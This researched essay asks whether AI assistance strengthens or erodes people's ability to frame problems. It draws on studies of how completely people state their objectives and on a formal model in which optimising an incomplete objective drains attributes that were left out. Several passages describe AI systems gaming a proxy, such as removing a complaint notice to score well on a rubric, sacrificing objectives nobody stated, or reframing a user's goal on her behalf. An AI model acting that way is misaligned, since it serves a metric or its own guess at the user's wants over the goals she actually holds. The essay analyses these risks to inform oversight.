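# Does AI assistance strengthen or erode the human ability to frame problems?

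## What problem framing is and how it reaches an AI system

Problem framing is deciding what a problem is about, which objectives (the things a person wants a decision or task to achieve) matter, and what would count as solving it. The result is a frame, one particular view of what the problem is. Psychologists and design researchers have studied problem framing since the 1960s. People now hand tasks to large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and answer requests in ordinary language. This gives problem framing a new role, because whoever hands over a task has to frame it first. LLMs can also help with the framing, which could make people better or worse at doing it.

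The usual teaching example is a slow elevator. *Are You Solving the Right Problems?* (Wedell-Wedellsborg, 2017) sets it in an office building whose tenants complain about the wait and threaten to break their leases. Most people who hear the story propose a new elevator, a stronger motor or a better control algorithm. Building managers propose mirrors next to the elevator, because people lose track of time when they can look at themselves. The mirrors address a different problem, which is that waiting is boring. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which employees complain and a faster elevator would be unsafe, so people who keep treating speed as the problem can't solve it. Wedell-Wedellsborg reports that mirrors work very well against complaints but gives no figures, so the story is better as an illustration than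 as evidence.

Choosing between the motor and the algorithm is problem solving, because both answers assume that the elevator is too slow. Rewording the problem keeps that assumption too, so a manager who changes "the elevator is slow" to "vertical transport fails to meet tenant expectations" will still call the elevator engineer. Shin and colleagues note that people often mistake reframing for this kind of rephrasing. In practice, a new statement reframes the problem if it allows solutions that the old one ruled out or changes what would count as success. "The wait is boring" meets this test. So does a third frame that Wedell-Wedellsborg offers, in which too many people want the elevator at the same moment and the remedy is to stagger lunch breaks. He adds that the original frame need not be wrong, since a new elevator would probably work, and he doubts that most problems have a single "real"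 version.

The elevator example also shows why objectives need sorting. The owner wants a faster elevator because it would shorten the wait, a shorter wait because it would reduce complaints, and fewer complaints because she wants her tenants to stay. Keeping the tenants is a fundamental objective, one she wants for its own sake in the decision at hand. The rest are means objectives, which she wants only because they help her achieve another objective. If she also cares about the tenants' comfort for its own sake, she has two fundamental objectives, and they can conflict.

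According to Wedell-Wedellsborg, animal shelters in the United States took in more than 3 million dogs a year, found homes for about 1.4 million, and treated the gap as a shortage of people willing to adopt. But adoption was only a means of reducing the number of homeless dogs. In 2013 Lori Weise, who runs a rescue group in Los Angeles, began asking families who came to give up a dog whether they would rather keep it. She then helped with the problem that had brought them there, such as a landlord's deposit or a rabies shot. Three quarters of the families wanted to keep their pets, and her group's cost per animal fell from about $85 to about $60. These are the group's own figures, with no comparison group, but even a very good poster campaign for adoption would not have led anyone to the idea of helping families keep their dogs.

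### How researchers describe framing

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Donald Schön, who wrote about "problem setting" in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He argued that professional technique can pick the best means once the ends are clear, but when the ends are confused or in conflict, there is not yet a problem for it to solve. Someone first has to choose what to attend to, set its boundaries and make it coherent enough to say what is wrong. In the elevator case, the engineer attends to the machine and the building manager to the people waiting for it. Schön also thought that practitioners test a frame by acting on it and watching what happens, so framing continues throughout a project.

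The design researcher Kees Dorst turned this into a method. *The core of 'design thinking' and its application* (2011) expresses the reasoning he sees behind design as an equation: a thing (the "what") plus a working principle (the "how") leads to a value. In an ordinary technical task, the working principle and the value are known and only the thing is missing. In a hard design task, the designer knows only the value to aim for and has neither the thing nor the working principle. A frame supplies a working principle for reaching that value, and the designer can then look for the thing. Shin and colleagues give Dorst's template for writing down a frame. Filled in for the elevator example, it reads: if the problem of slow elevators is approached as if it were a problem of boring waits, then the direction of solutions could be a more interesting lobby.

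Dorst, in *Frame innovation, create new thinking by design*, divides frame creation into nine steps. A designer begins with the solutions that have already failed and asks what makes the problem hard. The designer then considers the people involved, those who might become involved, and the themes that run through what they all care about. The designer proposes frames only after this, and uses the remaining steps to test whether the frames lead to anything feasible and worth having. Most of the work comes before the frame, so an LLM that produces a finished frame at once skips that work, which may help or harm.

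Vermaas, Dorst and Thurgood (2015) define framing more formally in *Framing in Design*. They write a client's task as a pair (S, G), where S is the present situation and G is the goal. To frame the task is to treat S as a situation of some type T, which makes available the solutions people normally use for that type. The task then becomes (S, G, F[T]), where F[T] is the frame. Their example is Kings Cross, a nightlife district of Sydney with a lot of drunken violence. The city had treated it as a crime scene and sent more police. Designers kept the same goal, a more peaceful district, but changed T by treating Kings Cross as a badly organised music festival. This led to about twenty ideas, including signs to a station with all-night trains and friendly guides on the street.

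But designers may also replace G itself with a reformulated goal, and Vermaas and colleagues show that the resulting design can meet the new goal without meeting the client's own. This can happen even when the new goal is the deeper one. If the city wants less disorder because the public is angry, a publicity campaign might calm the public without reducing the disorder. Similarly, an adviser who concludes that the elevator owner "really" wants to keep her tenants could recommend a rent discount without shortening the wait. Problem framing, as defined above, includes both reframing the situation and reframing the goal. Reframing the goal is the riskier of the two when someone else does it on the owner's behalf.

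The best-known evidence on whether framing ability affects results comes from an art school. In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 students an hour to choose from the same 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life. Sawyer recounts the experiment in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. About half the students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent the hour developing the drawing. The others handled the objects, rearranged them and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes. The psychologists called this second approach problem finding, and a panel of art critics judged the resulting drawings more original. Five years after graduation, the problem finders were also much more successful as artists, while eight of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had left art.

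The sample is small. The students also chose how to work, so those who cared more about art may have both explored longer and stayed in the profession. A still life also has no client. The study does support the claims that people differ in how much they look for a problem before they start solving one, and that an observer can measure the difference.

### Four channels from a human frame to an AI system

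Working harder on a badly framed problem rarely fixes the framing. Wedell-Wedellsborg describes a team at the children's channel Nickelodeon whose new app lost almost every child at sign-up, when it asked for the household's cable password. The team thought this was a usability problem and tested hundreds of different sign-up screens, with no result. Then they found that the request made children afraid of getting into trouble. A short video telling children it was fine to ask a parent raised sign-ups tenfold. An AI system could have run the hundreds of tests in an afternoon without getting any closer to this solution.

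Much therefore depends on how a person conveys the frame to the AI system. A specification is the statement of what someone wants that an AI system receives or trains on, and the specifier is the person who writes or approves it. A specifier can approve a text that an AI system drafted. A human frame reaches an AI system through four main channels: prompts, grading rubrics, preference comparisons and written principles. The owner's request, "reduce complaints about the elevators", leads to different results depending on the channel.

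In a prompt, the owner types the request. Her wording makes the elevators the subject and complaints the measure of success, but leaves out the leases, the budget and the tenants' comfort. A new motor, mirrors, or taking down the notice that tells tenants where to complain would each satisfy the request. The LLM has to fill in what she left out from what it learned in training. The advantage of a prompt is that the owner sees the answer within seconds and can object, and a bad frame spoils only one conversation.

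A grading rubric is a list of criteria with points, which a person or another AI model uses to score answers. Developers use these scores to compare systems and as a reward in training. An invented rubric for the elevator task might give five points if the plan shortens the average wait, three if it costs little, and two if it is safe. An expensive new motor would score seven and mirrors would score five. Whoever wrote the first line chose the speed frame before any system produced an answer. If that line is changed to "reduces complaints", mirrors score ten, but so does taking down the notice. To separate the two, the rubric writer has to think in advance of another line, such as "tenants can still report faults". A mistake in a rubric also spreads further than one in a prompt, because training on it affects every later user.

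When a developer trains an LLM on preference comparisons, nobody writes the frame down. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then trains the LLM to produce answers that score highly. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If 70 of 100 raters prefer the motor to the mirrors, the fitted difference in score is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, and training shifts the LLM somewhat towards motors. The difference would be the same even if all 100 raters agreed that each plan was good of its kind and disagreed only about whether the problem was speed or boredom. The raters' frames have gone into the system, but nobody can recover them afterwards. The nearest thing to a specification is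 the instruction sheet that the developer gives the raters.

Written principles are general rules that a developer sets for a model's conduct, and the model can learn to follow them by judging and revising its own answers against them. They also apply to situations their writers probably never considered, such as the elevator case. A model that follows the principle "serve the user's underlying goal, even where the literal request falls short of it" may ask the owner about her leases, or may assume that it knows about them and propose the rent discount. Under "do what the user asks, as stated", it would address only the complaints. The choice of principle therefore affects how much the AI system may reframe a problem on a user's behalf, and Vermaas and colleagues warn that such reframing risks meeting a goal the client never had.

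In practice the channels overlap. The owner's one-line prompt goes to a model that other people have already shaped through their rubrics, comparisons and principles, and those people had their own frames. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021) observe that people tend to frame social problems in ways that avoid change or blame individuals for the failings of a system. Raters and rubric writers presumably do this too.

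### Scalable oversight, the worry and the hope

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise AI work that is too difficult or plentiful for them to check alone. Suppose an AI system rewrites the elevator control software for 400 buildings overnight. The owner cannot read the code, so a second AI system searches it for faults and explains them to her, and she judges the ones that matter. Protocols divide the checking differently, but all of them require the person to say what she wants. The second system may point out that the new software makes people on the top floors wait longer so that everyone else waits less. Whether that is a fault depends on her objectives, and if she has never considered the top floors, she has no standard for deciding.

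The worry begins when AI also helps set that standard. If the owner takes her objectives from an AI system's draft, later checks only compare AI work with AI-written objectives, so they can't reveal an objective the draft left out. She also gets less practice at setting objectives herself, the one task that might have shown her the omission. In the extreme case, she is still nominally in charge of a process whose aims she did not choose and could no longer restate without help.

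People also leave things out when they specify problems without AI. In Wedell-Wedellsborg's surveys of 106 senior executives in 17 countries, 85% agreed that their organisations were bad at diagnosing problems, though the surveys collected opinions and did not test this ability. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, attribute the weakness to what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality: people can hold only a few possibilities in mind and tend to stop at the first acceptable one. They expect LLMs to widen the search, because an LLM can lay out many more frames than a person would reach alone. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment to test this expectation, and they list over-reliance among the limits.

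The hope that AI assistance will strengthen problem framing is strongest where the system acts as a good outsider would. Wedell-Wedellsborg considers bringing in outsiders the most helpful practice in reframing. He tells of managers who were planning innovation training for their staff until the general manager's assistant, Charlotte, remarked that she had watched three earlier management teams try something similar and fail. She offered no solution, but her remark led the managers to see for themselves that their employees lacked motivation, not skill. An LLM can make remarks of that kind at any hour and for almost nothing, though without Charlotte's twelve years of experience in the company. A person who hears enough of them might learn to ask the same questions unprompted.

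### Three outcomes to keep apart

The hope and the worry about AI assistance are partly about different things, the quality of the frames people produce with it and their ability to frame problems without it. Shin and colleagues report from an experiment with 280 designers that LLM help did not improve the quality of frames. This result doesn't show how well the designers could frame problems the next day without the LLM.

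Assisted performance is the quality of a person's work while AI is available. To measure it for problem framing, an experimenter can assign some people to work with an LLM and others to work without one, then have experts rate the resulting frames without knowing which group produced them. Shin and colleagues used ratings of novelty and usefulness. Another measure is the share of relevant objectives that a person lists. This requires a reference list, and whoever compiles it is also framing the problem.

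Retained ability is how well a person does the same kind of work once AI is taken away. Measuring it requires a later session with a new problem and no AI, preferably after some days, and a comparison group that spent the same time practising without AI. Without that group, an experimenter cannot tell whether people lost the skill or never had it. Testing people before they use AI also helps, since they start from very different levels.

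Authorship of the frame is how far a frame expresses the person's own values rather than the AI's suggestions. It is the hardest of the three to measure. Shin and colleagues asked designers how much they felt they owned their frames, but a person can feel full ownership of an idea that an AI suggested a minute earlier. A better design would record people's objectives before they see any AI output, then randomly assign them different suggestions. If the final frames follow the assigned suggestions, authorship is low, however much ownership people feel. Who first worded an objective is a poor guide to authorship. If an LLM mentions tenants in wheelchairs and the owner realises that she cares about them a great deal, the resulting frame expresses her values better than her own first draft did. It would help to ask her again a week later, with the suggestion out of sight, whether she still wants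 to include that objective.

A person can do well on one outcome and badly on another. With an LLM, the owner might produce an excellent frame for the elevator problem but be unable to frame the car park problem on her own a month later, which would mean high assisted performance but low retained ability. Or she might learn a great deal from the LLM and frame the car park problem well unaided, but use objectives that she absorbed from it and never weighed against her own. A test of retained ability would then show a gain even though authorship had fallen. A frame can also be wholly hers and still be poor, as it would be if she had always wanted a faster elevator but her tenants were leaving because of the rent.

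## How completely people state their objectives without AI

Listing objectives is the part of problem framing that researchers have measured best. When people write down what they want from a decision that matters to them, they name about half of the objectives that they later accept as relevant. Most of the evidence comes from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney and two colleagues. Their results agree closely across groups. However, they identified the missing objectives by showing people a list, which may have given people new objectives as well as reminded them of old ones.

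Keeney came to the question through value-focused thinking, which he set out in a 1992 book. People usually start a decision by comparing the options in front of them. In value-focused thinking, they first write down their objectives, then use them to find and compare options. An analyst gets from means objectives to fundamental ones by repeatedly asking why each item matters, moving, for example, from the elevator owner's shorter wait to keeping her tenants. Keeney (2021) argues that this early work influences a decision much more than the later comparison of options. The approach only works if people can say what they want, and decision researchers long assumed that anyone who knew the subject could.

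### List, tick, match and rank

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested that assumption on a choice their subjects had already made in real life. They asked 84 MBA students to imagine that they had not yet picked a business school. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each student wrote down every objective relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines.
2. The student turned to a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and ticked the relevant ones. The researchers had compiled it by brainstorming and by talking to former students.
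3. The student matched the objectives from the first page to the ticked ones. One written objective could match several entries.
4. The student ranked the ten most important.

A ticked objective counts as self-generated if it matches one on the student's own list, and as recognised if the student left it out but accepted it on seeing it. The share of ticked objectives that are self-generated shows how complete that list was.

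The 62 students who filled in everything correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had generated 6.0 of these themselves and only recognised the other 7.6, so their own lists were 44% complete. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 10% had missed their top one.

The average student had missed only 1.4 of their top five objectives, so the 71% sounds worse than it is. If importance had no effect on what people remember, that average would have been 2.8. Students had missed about half of the objectives ranked six to ten. So people do tend to think of the objectives that matter most to them, but not reliably.

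Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the main reason students missed objectives. If it were, students who wrote short lists should have recognised more objectives afterwards, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern (the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.18, and not significant). This isn't conclusive, since students who care about more things would have more objectives of both kinds, which could hide an effect of effort. In a later study in the same paper, which addresses effort more directly, 28 first-year students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still came up with only 6.8 of their 14.8 relevant objectives.

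Students may also have ranked their own ideas higher to look competent. The researchers therefore repeated the business school study with 70 executive MBA students and waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that students would find it harder to remember which objectives were their own. Completeness was almost the same, at 6.6 of 14.3 objectives. This time 35% had missed their most important objective and 79% had missed one of their top five. The rise from 10% to 35% may mean that the first study understated the problem, or that people rank less carefully by email a week later. Recognised objectives made up 38% of the top tens, so a random ranking would have put one in first place 38% of the time.

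"About half" is a rough figure because it depends on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for improving a résumé, working at a respected company and becoming more attractive to employers. A student who wrote "help me get a good job" and matched it to one entry would count as having missed the others, though for her they may only be means to the objective she named. Bond and colleagues did not separate means from fundamental objectives, because one person's means can be another person's end. But the distinction affects how much an omission matters. Someone who leaves out a means objective can still compare options properly if she has included the fundamental one, though she may fail to think of a good option. Generous matching has the opposite effect on the figure, making people seem to omit less than they did. One student matched "has a multicultural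 and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an entry about meeting senior managers.

### Executives and wastewater planners

The 2008 paper also describes a case at Seagate, a disk-drive maker that bought about a dozen software firms in the 1990s and needed to turn them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half. Six named no objectives in the category of contributing to customer value.

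The managers agreed that the combined list described the company's objectives. The 36% is not quite comparable with the student figures, though, because a manager can accept a colleague's objective for the company without having held it before. The case does show that none of these well-informed managers could have listed all the company's objectives alone.

Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, found a larger gap outside business. They asked 71 stakeholders across five Swiss decisions about wastewater infrastructure for their objectives. Participants averaged 3.3 objectives when brainstorming and 12 with a master list. Together they named 30 to 38 distinct objectives for each decision, and five to nine participants were enough to produce them all. Asking a few more people is therefore a good way to complete a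 list of objectives, at least for a public decision.

These findings don't show that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that they do. A student who forgot about electives may well have chosen the same school with a complete list.

### Why people miss objectives and what helps

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) began by asking people why they had missed some of their own objectives. They had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, mark their objectives on a list of 36, and explain why the two sets differed. In 36% of the 78 usable answers, students indicated that they had not thought enough about the decision. In another 49%, they described thinking too narrowly; one student "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Only 5% felt that they had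 no need to list objectives. People often don't know why something slipped their minds, so these explanations are better treated as hypotheses.

The researchers then looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They sorted the objectives on each master list into four categories. Without narrow thinking, a student who had generated a share p of all her relevant objectives should have generated about p × n of the n objectives in each category. In the first business school study, students generated an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, where the formula gives 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst, where it gives 1.36. The researchers read this as a strong sign of narrow thinking.

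But the researchers had ranked each student's categories by how many objectives she generated in each, and one category will come out ahead by luck alone. If a student has 14 relevant objectives, divided 4, 4, 3 and 3 between the categories, and recalls six at random, her best category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and her worst about 0.6. Chance could explain most of the pattern. The better evidence about narrow and shallow thinking comes from three experiments on what helps people generate objectives.

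In the first, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic, then tried again on a page divided into categories, such as "personal objectives after graduating". The second attempt raised the number of relevant objectives they had listed from 9.6 to about 12.5 on average, out of 21.9. The students rated the additions nearly as important as the originals, at 7.3 against 7.7 on a nine-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the categories or from having a second try.

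The second experiment gave 158 new MBA students one try each, on one of three versions of the page. Students given blank lines wrote 9.2 objectives on average and later recognised 7.9 that they had missed. Those given category names wrote 12.7 but also missed 7.9, so their lists were more detailed but no more complete. The third group's page began with four sample objectives. After an adjustment for the samples, this group wrote 10.5 objectives, not significantly more than the group with blank lines, and missed 10.8, significantly more than either other group.

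That result counts against giving examples, but how much harm they did is uncertain. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might have done better. Students may also have left the printed samples unmatched because they had not written them. Students given blank lines came up with an average of 2.2 of the same four objectives, so unmatched samples could explain up to 2.2 of the 2.9 extra misses. The paper adjusts the number of objectives written to account for the samples, but it describes no adjustment to the number missed.

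The third experiment tested how best to ask people for more objectives. After listing an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, 295 MBA students each received one of six requests to extend their lists. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

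| Request | Students who added any | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list, no warning | 20% | 0.55 |
| Warning, add any | 88% | 2.77 |
| Warning, add at least three | 87% | 3.08 |
| Warning, add at least six | 94% | 3.90 |
| Warning, add at least nine | 87% | 4.87 |
| Warning, add any, with four category names | 81% | 3.56 |

The warning accounted for most of the increase in objectives. Without it, four in five students reviewed their lists and added nothing. Students also listed more objectives when given a higher target, and they did not pad their lists with trivia, since they rated the additions almost as highly as the originals (7.23 against 7.28). Adding category names to the warning produced slightly more objectives, but the difference was not statistically significant.

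Category names and a challenge with a warning both worked better than examples, but the evidence for the challenge is stronger. Category names helped on a second attempt but did not reduce omissions on a first. In the Swiss study by Haag and colleagues, only the master list brought a substantial improvement, while category names and asking people to take someone else's perspective did not.

These results are a higher baseline for judging AI than the 44% people reach on a first attempt. An LLM that helps someone find three more objectives is about as effective as a paragraph of printed text. Bond and colleagues also recommend that people write their own list, try to double it, and only then look at a ready-made list. They thought that most personal decisions would have no such list, but an LLM can now write one on request.

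### Whether the list creates what it finds

A student who ticks "alumni support" may already have cared about it and forgotten to write it down, or she may have started to care about it when she read the words. Her answers would look the same in both cases. In the second case, her first list did not omit an objective she held at the time, and the researchers changed what they were trying to measure by showing her the option.

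Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people often work out what they want only when asked, and that their answer depends on how the question is put. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. When naming a selling price, however, they asked more for the long shot 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% did so. People seem to set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little.

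In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic concludes that people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list" in their heads. In a later book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people build them from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. A printed list of 28 objectives is a very strong cue.

Still, most of Slovic's experiments support a narrower claim than the objection. In one, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives. Presumably both groups cared about lives and money but weighted them differently. This casts doubt on the importance rankings in the 2008 studies, but less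 on whether the students held the objectives they ticked. *Values and preferences*, a review article, adds that if "constructed" only means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed. In that sense the self-generated objectives are too.

Bond and colleagues ran their own check in the 2008 internship study by having the students rate their objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking the master list. The researchers also slipped in two other objectives. The "bogus" objective, mentoring other employees, had not been on the master list, and no student had written it down. The "baseline" objective, improving communication skills, had been on the list, but only five students had ticked it. Self-generated objectives scored 7.4 on average, recognised ones 6.8, the baseline 4.7 and the bogus one 2.9.

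The students were not agreeing to everything on the page, since they had also left about half of the master list unticked. But they had already ticked every recognised objective and had never endorsed the bogus one, so they may simply have stood by their earlier answers when rating them. A harder test would add attractive but invented objectives to the master list and count how many students ticked them. The five-day delay between ticking and rating helps somewhat. Dan Simon (2008) argues that constructed preferences serve the decision at hand and do not bind later ones, so an interest that came only from reading a list should fade. But five days may be too short for students who were still looking for an internship.

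The warnings in the 2010 experiment are better evidence, because most of them suggested no objectives. Students who read a warning listed three to five more objectives, which must have come from their own knowledge and values. In the dissertation study, 4.5 extra lines of writing yielded 2.9 extra matches with the master list. At that rate, the warnings recovered two or three of the roughly eight objectives that internship students usually miss, so at least a quarter of the gap looks like forgetting. Nobody has shown how many of the remaining objectives students already had in memory and how many they got from the lists.

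Some of these researchers see no harm in creating preferences if it's done openly. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about its values should work as architects, helping to build a defensible statement of values, and not as archaeologists, digging up one that already exists. He also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors help to construct a patient's preferences when they explain the options, and have to avoid dominating the patient as they do it. Aubert, McConville and colleagues (2022) faced the same difficulty in *Gamifying and evaluating problem structuring*, where they designed a card game to help people generate objectives without telling them what to think. They have piloted it with only ten students, too few to show whether it succeeds.

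A list can also keep people from naming objectives they would otherwise have named. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% when voters answered in their own words. Voters who heard the list could still name another issue, but only 8% did, while 43% of those who answered without it named an issue that was not among the five. The business school students wrote their own objectives before they saw the researchers' list, and on average 1.8 of those objectives matched nothing on it.

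## What an AI system does with objectives left unstated

When someone gives an AI system only some of her objectives, it may sacrifice one she left out, because taking resources away from it improves the ones she stated. Or the system may fill the gap with a default from its training that isn't specific to her. If the elevator owner asks only for shorter waits, a system might spend her whole maintenance budget on a faster motor, or it might add a routine safety inspection she never mentioned.

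When a system searches hard for the highest score on a stated measure, the main danger is that it will sacrifice objectives the user left unstated. Defaults matter more when an LLM writes an answer much like those in its training data, because it may fill in the unstated objectives with whatever is usual there. A coding agent that works until its program passes a set of tests can both sacrifice some unstated objectives and fill in others with defaults.

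### How optimisation drains an omitted objective

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that one of the most common ways for an objective to go wrong is to leave out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does serious harm. Their model describes the state of the world with a set of numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about and always wants more of. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until that objective is as high as the limits allow.

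If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a stated attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalize the omitted attribute, because the system can use the resources to raise stated ones.

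Suppose the elevator owner has 10 units of money to spend on the elevators, the lobby and the heating, and a plan's true value to her is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Square roots give diminishing returns, so equal shares of 3.33 are best and yield a value of 5.48. If her stated objective covers only the elevators and the lobby, the plan that scores highest on it puts 5 units into each and nothing into heating. That plan's true value is 4.47, which is 18% less than the best plan's.

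Suppose instead that true value is the sum of the natural logarithms. Equal shares give 3.61. Leaving 0.1 units for heating and splitting the rest equally lowers the value to 0.90, and leaving 0.001 units lowers it to −3.69. The value falls without limit as heating approaches zero. An unheated building is merely worse under the square-root formula, but under the logarithmic one no amount spent on the lobby can make up for the lack of heating.

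Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no bound. For every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person must be compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can go to infinity within the set. Optimising any incomplete objective then pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns make the condition likely to hold. The loss in the square-root example is bounded because heating can't go below zero, where its square root is zero.

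The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is very hard to measure, so they leave it and diversity out. True value is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, so true value rises for a while and then drops below its starting point. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

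### When an omission does little harm

The order of events matters in practice because few systems optimise anything to the limit. Suppose the owner now spends 8 of her 10 units on heating, and the system gradually moves money to the elevators and the lobby.

| Elevators | Lobby | Heating | Stated objective | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 | 2.08 |
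| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 | 3.47 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | −∞ |

A system that stopped at the third row would have served her almost as well as one with a complete objective. This is why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the model among several works that discuss limiting a system's optimisation power. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the stated objective keeps rising through the last row of the table.

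An omission also does less harm when the omitted attribute rises along with a stated one. Say the owner forgets elevator safety rather than heating, and each unit she spends on the elevators buys equal amounts of speed and safety. The best plan puts 8 units into the elevators and 2 into the lobby, for a value of 7.07. Without safety in the objective, the system splits the money equally between the two and reaches 6.71, a loss of 5%. Such cases are excluded by the model's assumption that raising any attribute always uses up some of the available resources. Many real objectives overlap like this, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much harm a typical omission does.

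Finally, the owner can correct the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the owner see the state of the world at regular intervals and then replace the objective or switch the system off. This alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because the system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before she reacts. They therefore also assume that the system wastes nothing and that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts. She can then ensure steady improvement by always naming the attributes on which a little more money would do the most good. In the table, these are the elevators and the lobby until heating falls to 3.33 units, when she has to start naming heating.

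They also consider a system that holds every omitted attribute fixed. That prevents the harm, but in this example heating would stay at 8 and nothing would improve. Such a system is also hard to build, because it would have to leave unchanged many things that nobody has listed.

Correction works in the model because the person knows the value of every attribute and leaves some out only because listing them all is impractical. An owner who has forgotten about heating must notice that the building is cold before she can correct the system. When the business school students saw a printed list of objectives, they accepted many they had not thought of themselves. Complaints from cold tenants might remind the owner in the same way, but damage that builds up slowly or falls on people she never hears from would not.

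### How language models fill the gaps

An LLM that answers a single prompt rarely maximizes one measure. It usually gives a conventional answer, which often includes things the user wanted but did not mention. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked the answers against all 20.

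In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. People also easily overlook these conditional requirements, because a developer who tries out a few examples may never encounter the relevant circumstance. The models met 65.2% of the requirements drawn from existing developers' prompts without being told, so developers seem to write many instructions for things the model would have done anyway.

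The 41.1% figure probably overstates how well a model can supply one person's missing objectives. An LLM, GPT-4o, extracted or proposed the requirements, and the researchers dropped the very specific ones to keep those that many developers would share. An objective peculiar to one owner and one building would be harder to guess. However, the models they tested are now old, and the strongest, o3-mini, did somewhat better, at 44.7%. Current models may well supply more of the common requirements that people leave unstated.

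Relying on a default is also risky because it can change without notice. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that readers could skim, even if a developer's prompt stayed the same.

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. An automatic search for the requirements worth stating gave better results and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the search needs a full list of requirements to choose from, so somebody still has to think of them.

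A user might try to find a gap in a request by asking an LLM the same thing several times and seeing whether the answers differ. Some programming tools do this by generating several programs from one description, running them on the same inputs, and asking the programmer a question if the results differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption behind these tools on three coding models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept generating programs for each task until two behaved differently or they reached a set number, k. If all k programs agree, a formula gives an upper limit on the chance that the next one would differ. For 95% confidence that this chance is at most 5%, k has to be 59.

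The models often agreed on a wrong answer. One task was to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. Every program returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. The models gave consistent wrong answers like this on about 3%, 11% and 32% of the tasks in three standard benchmarks. When the researchers used task descriptions that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share rose from 11% to more than half on some versions of the second benchmark.

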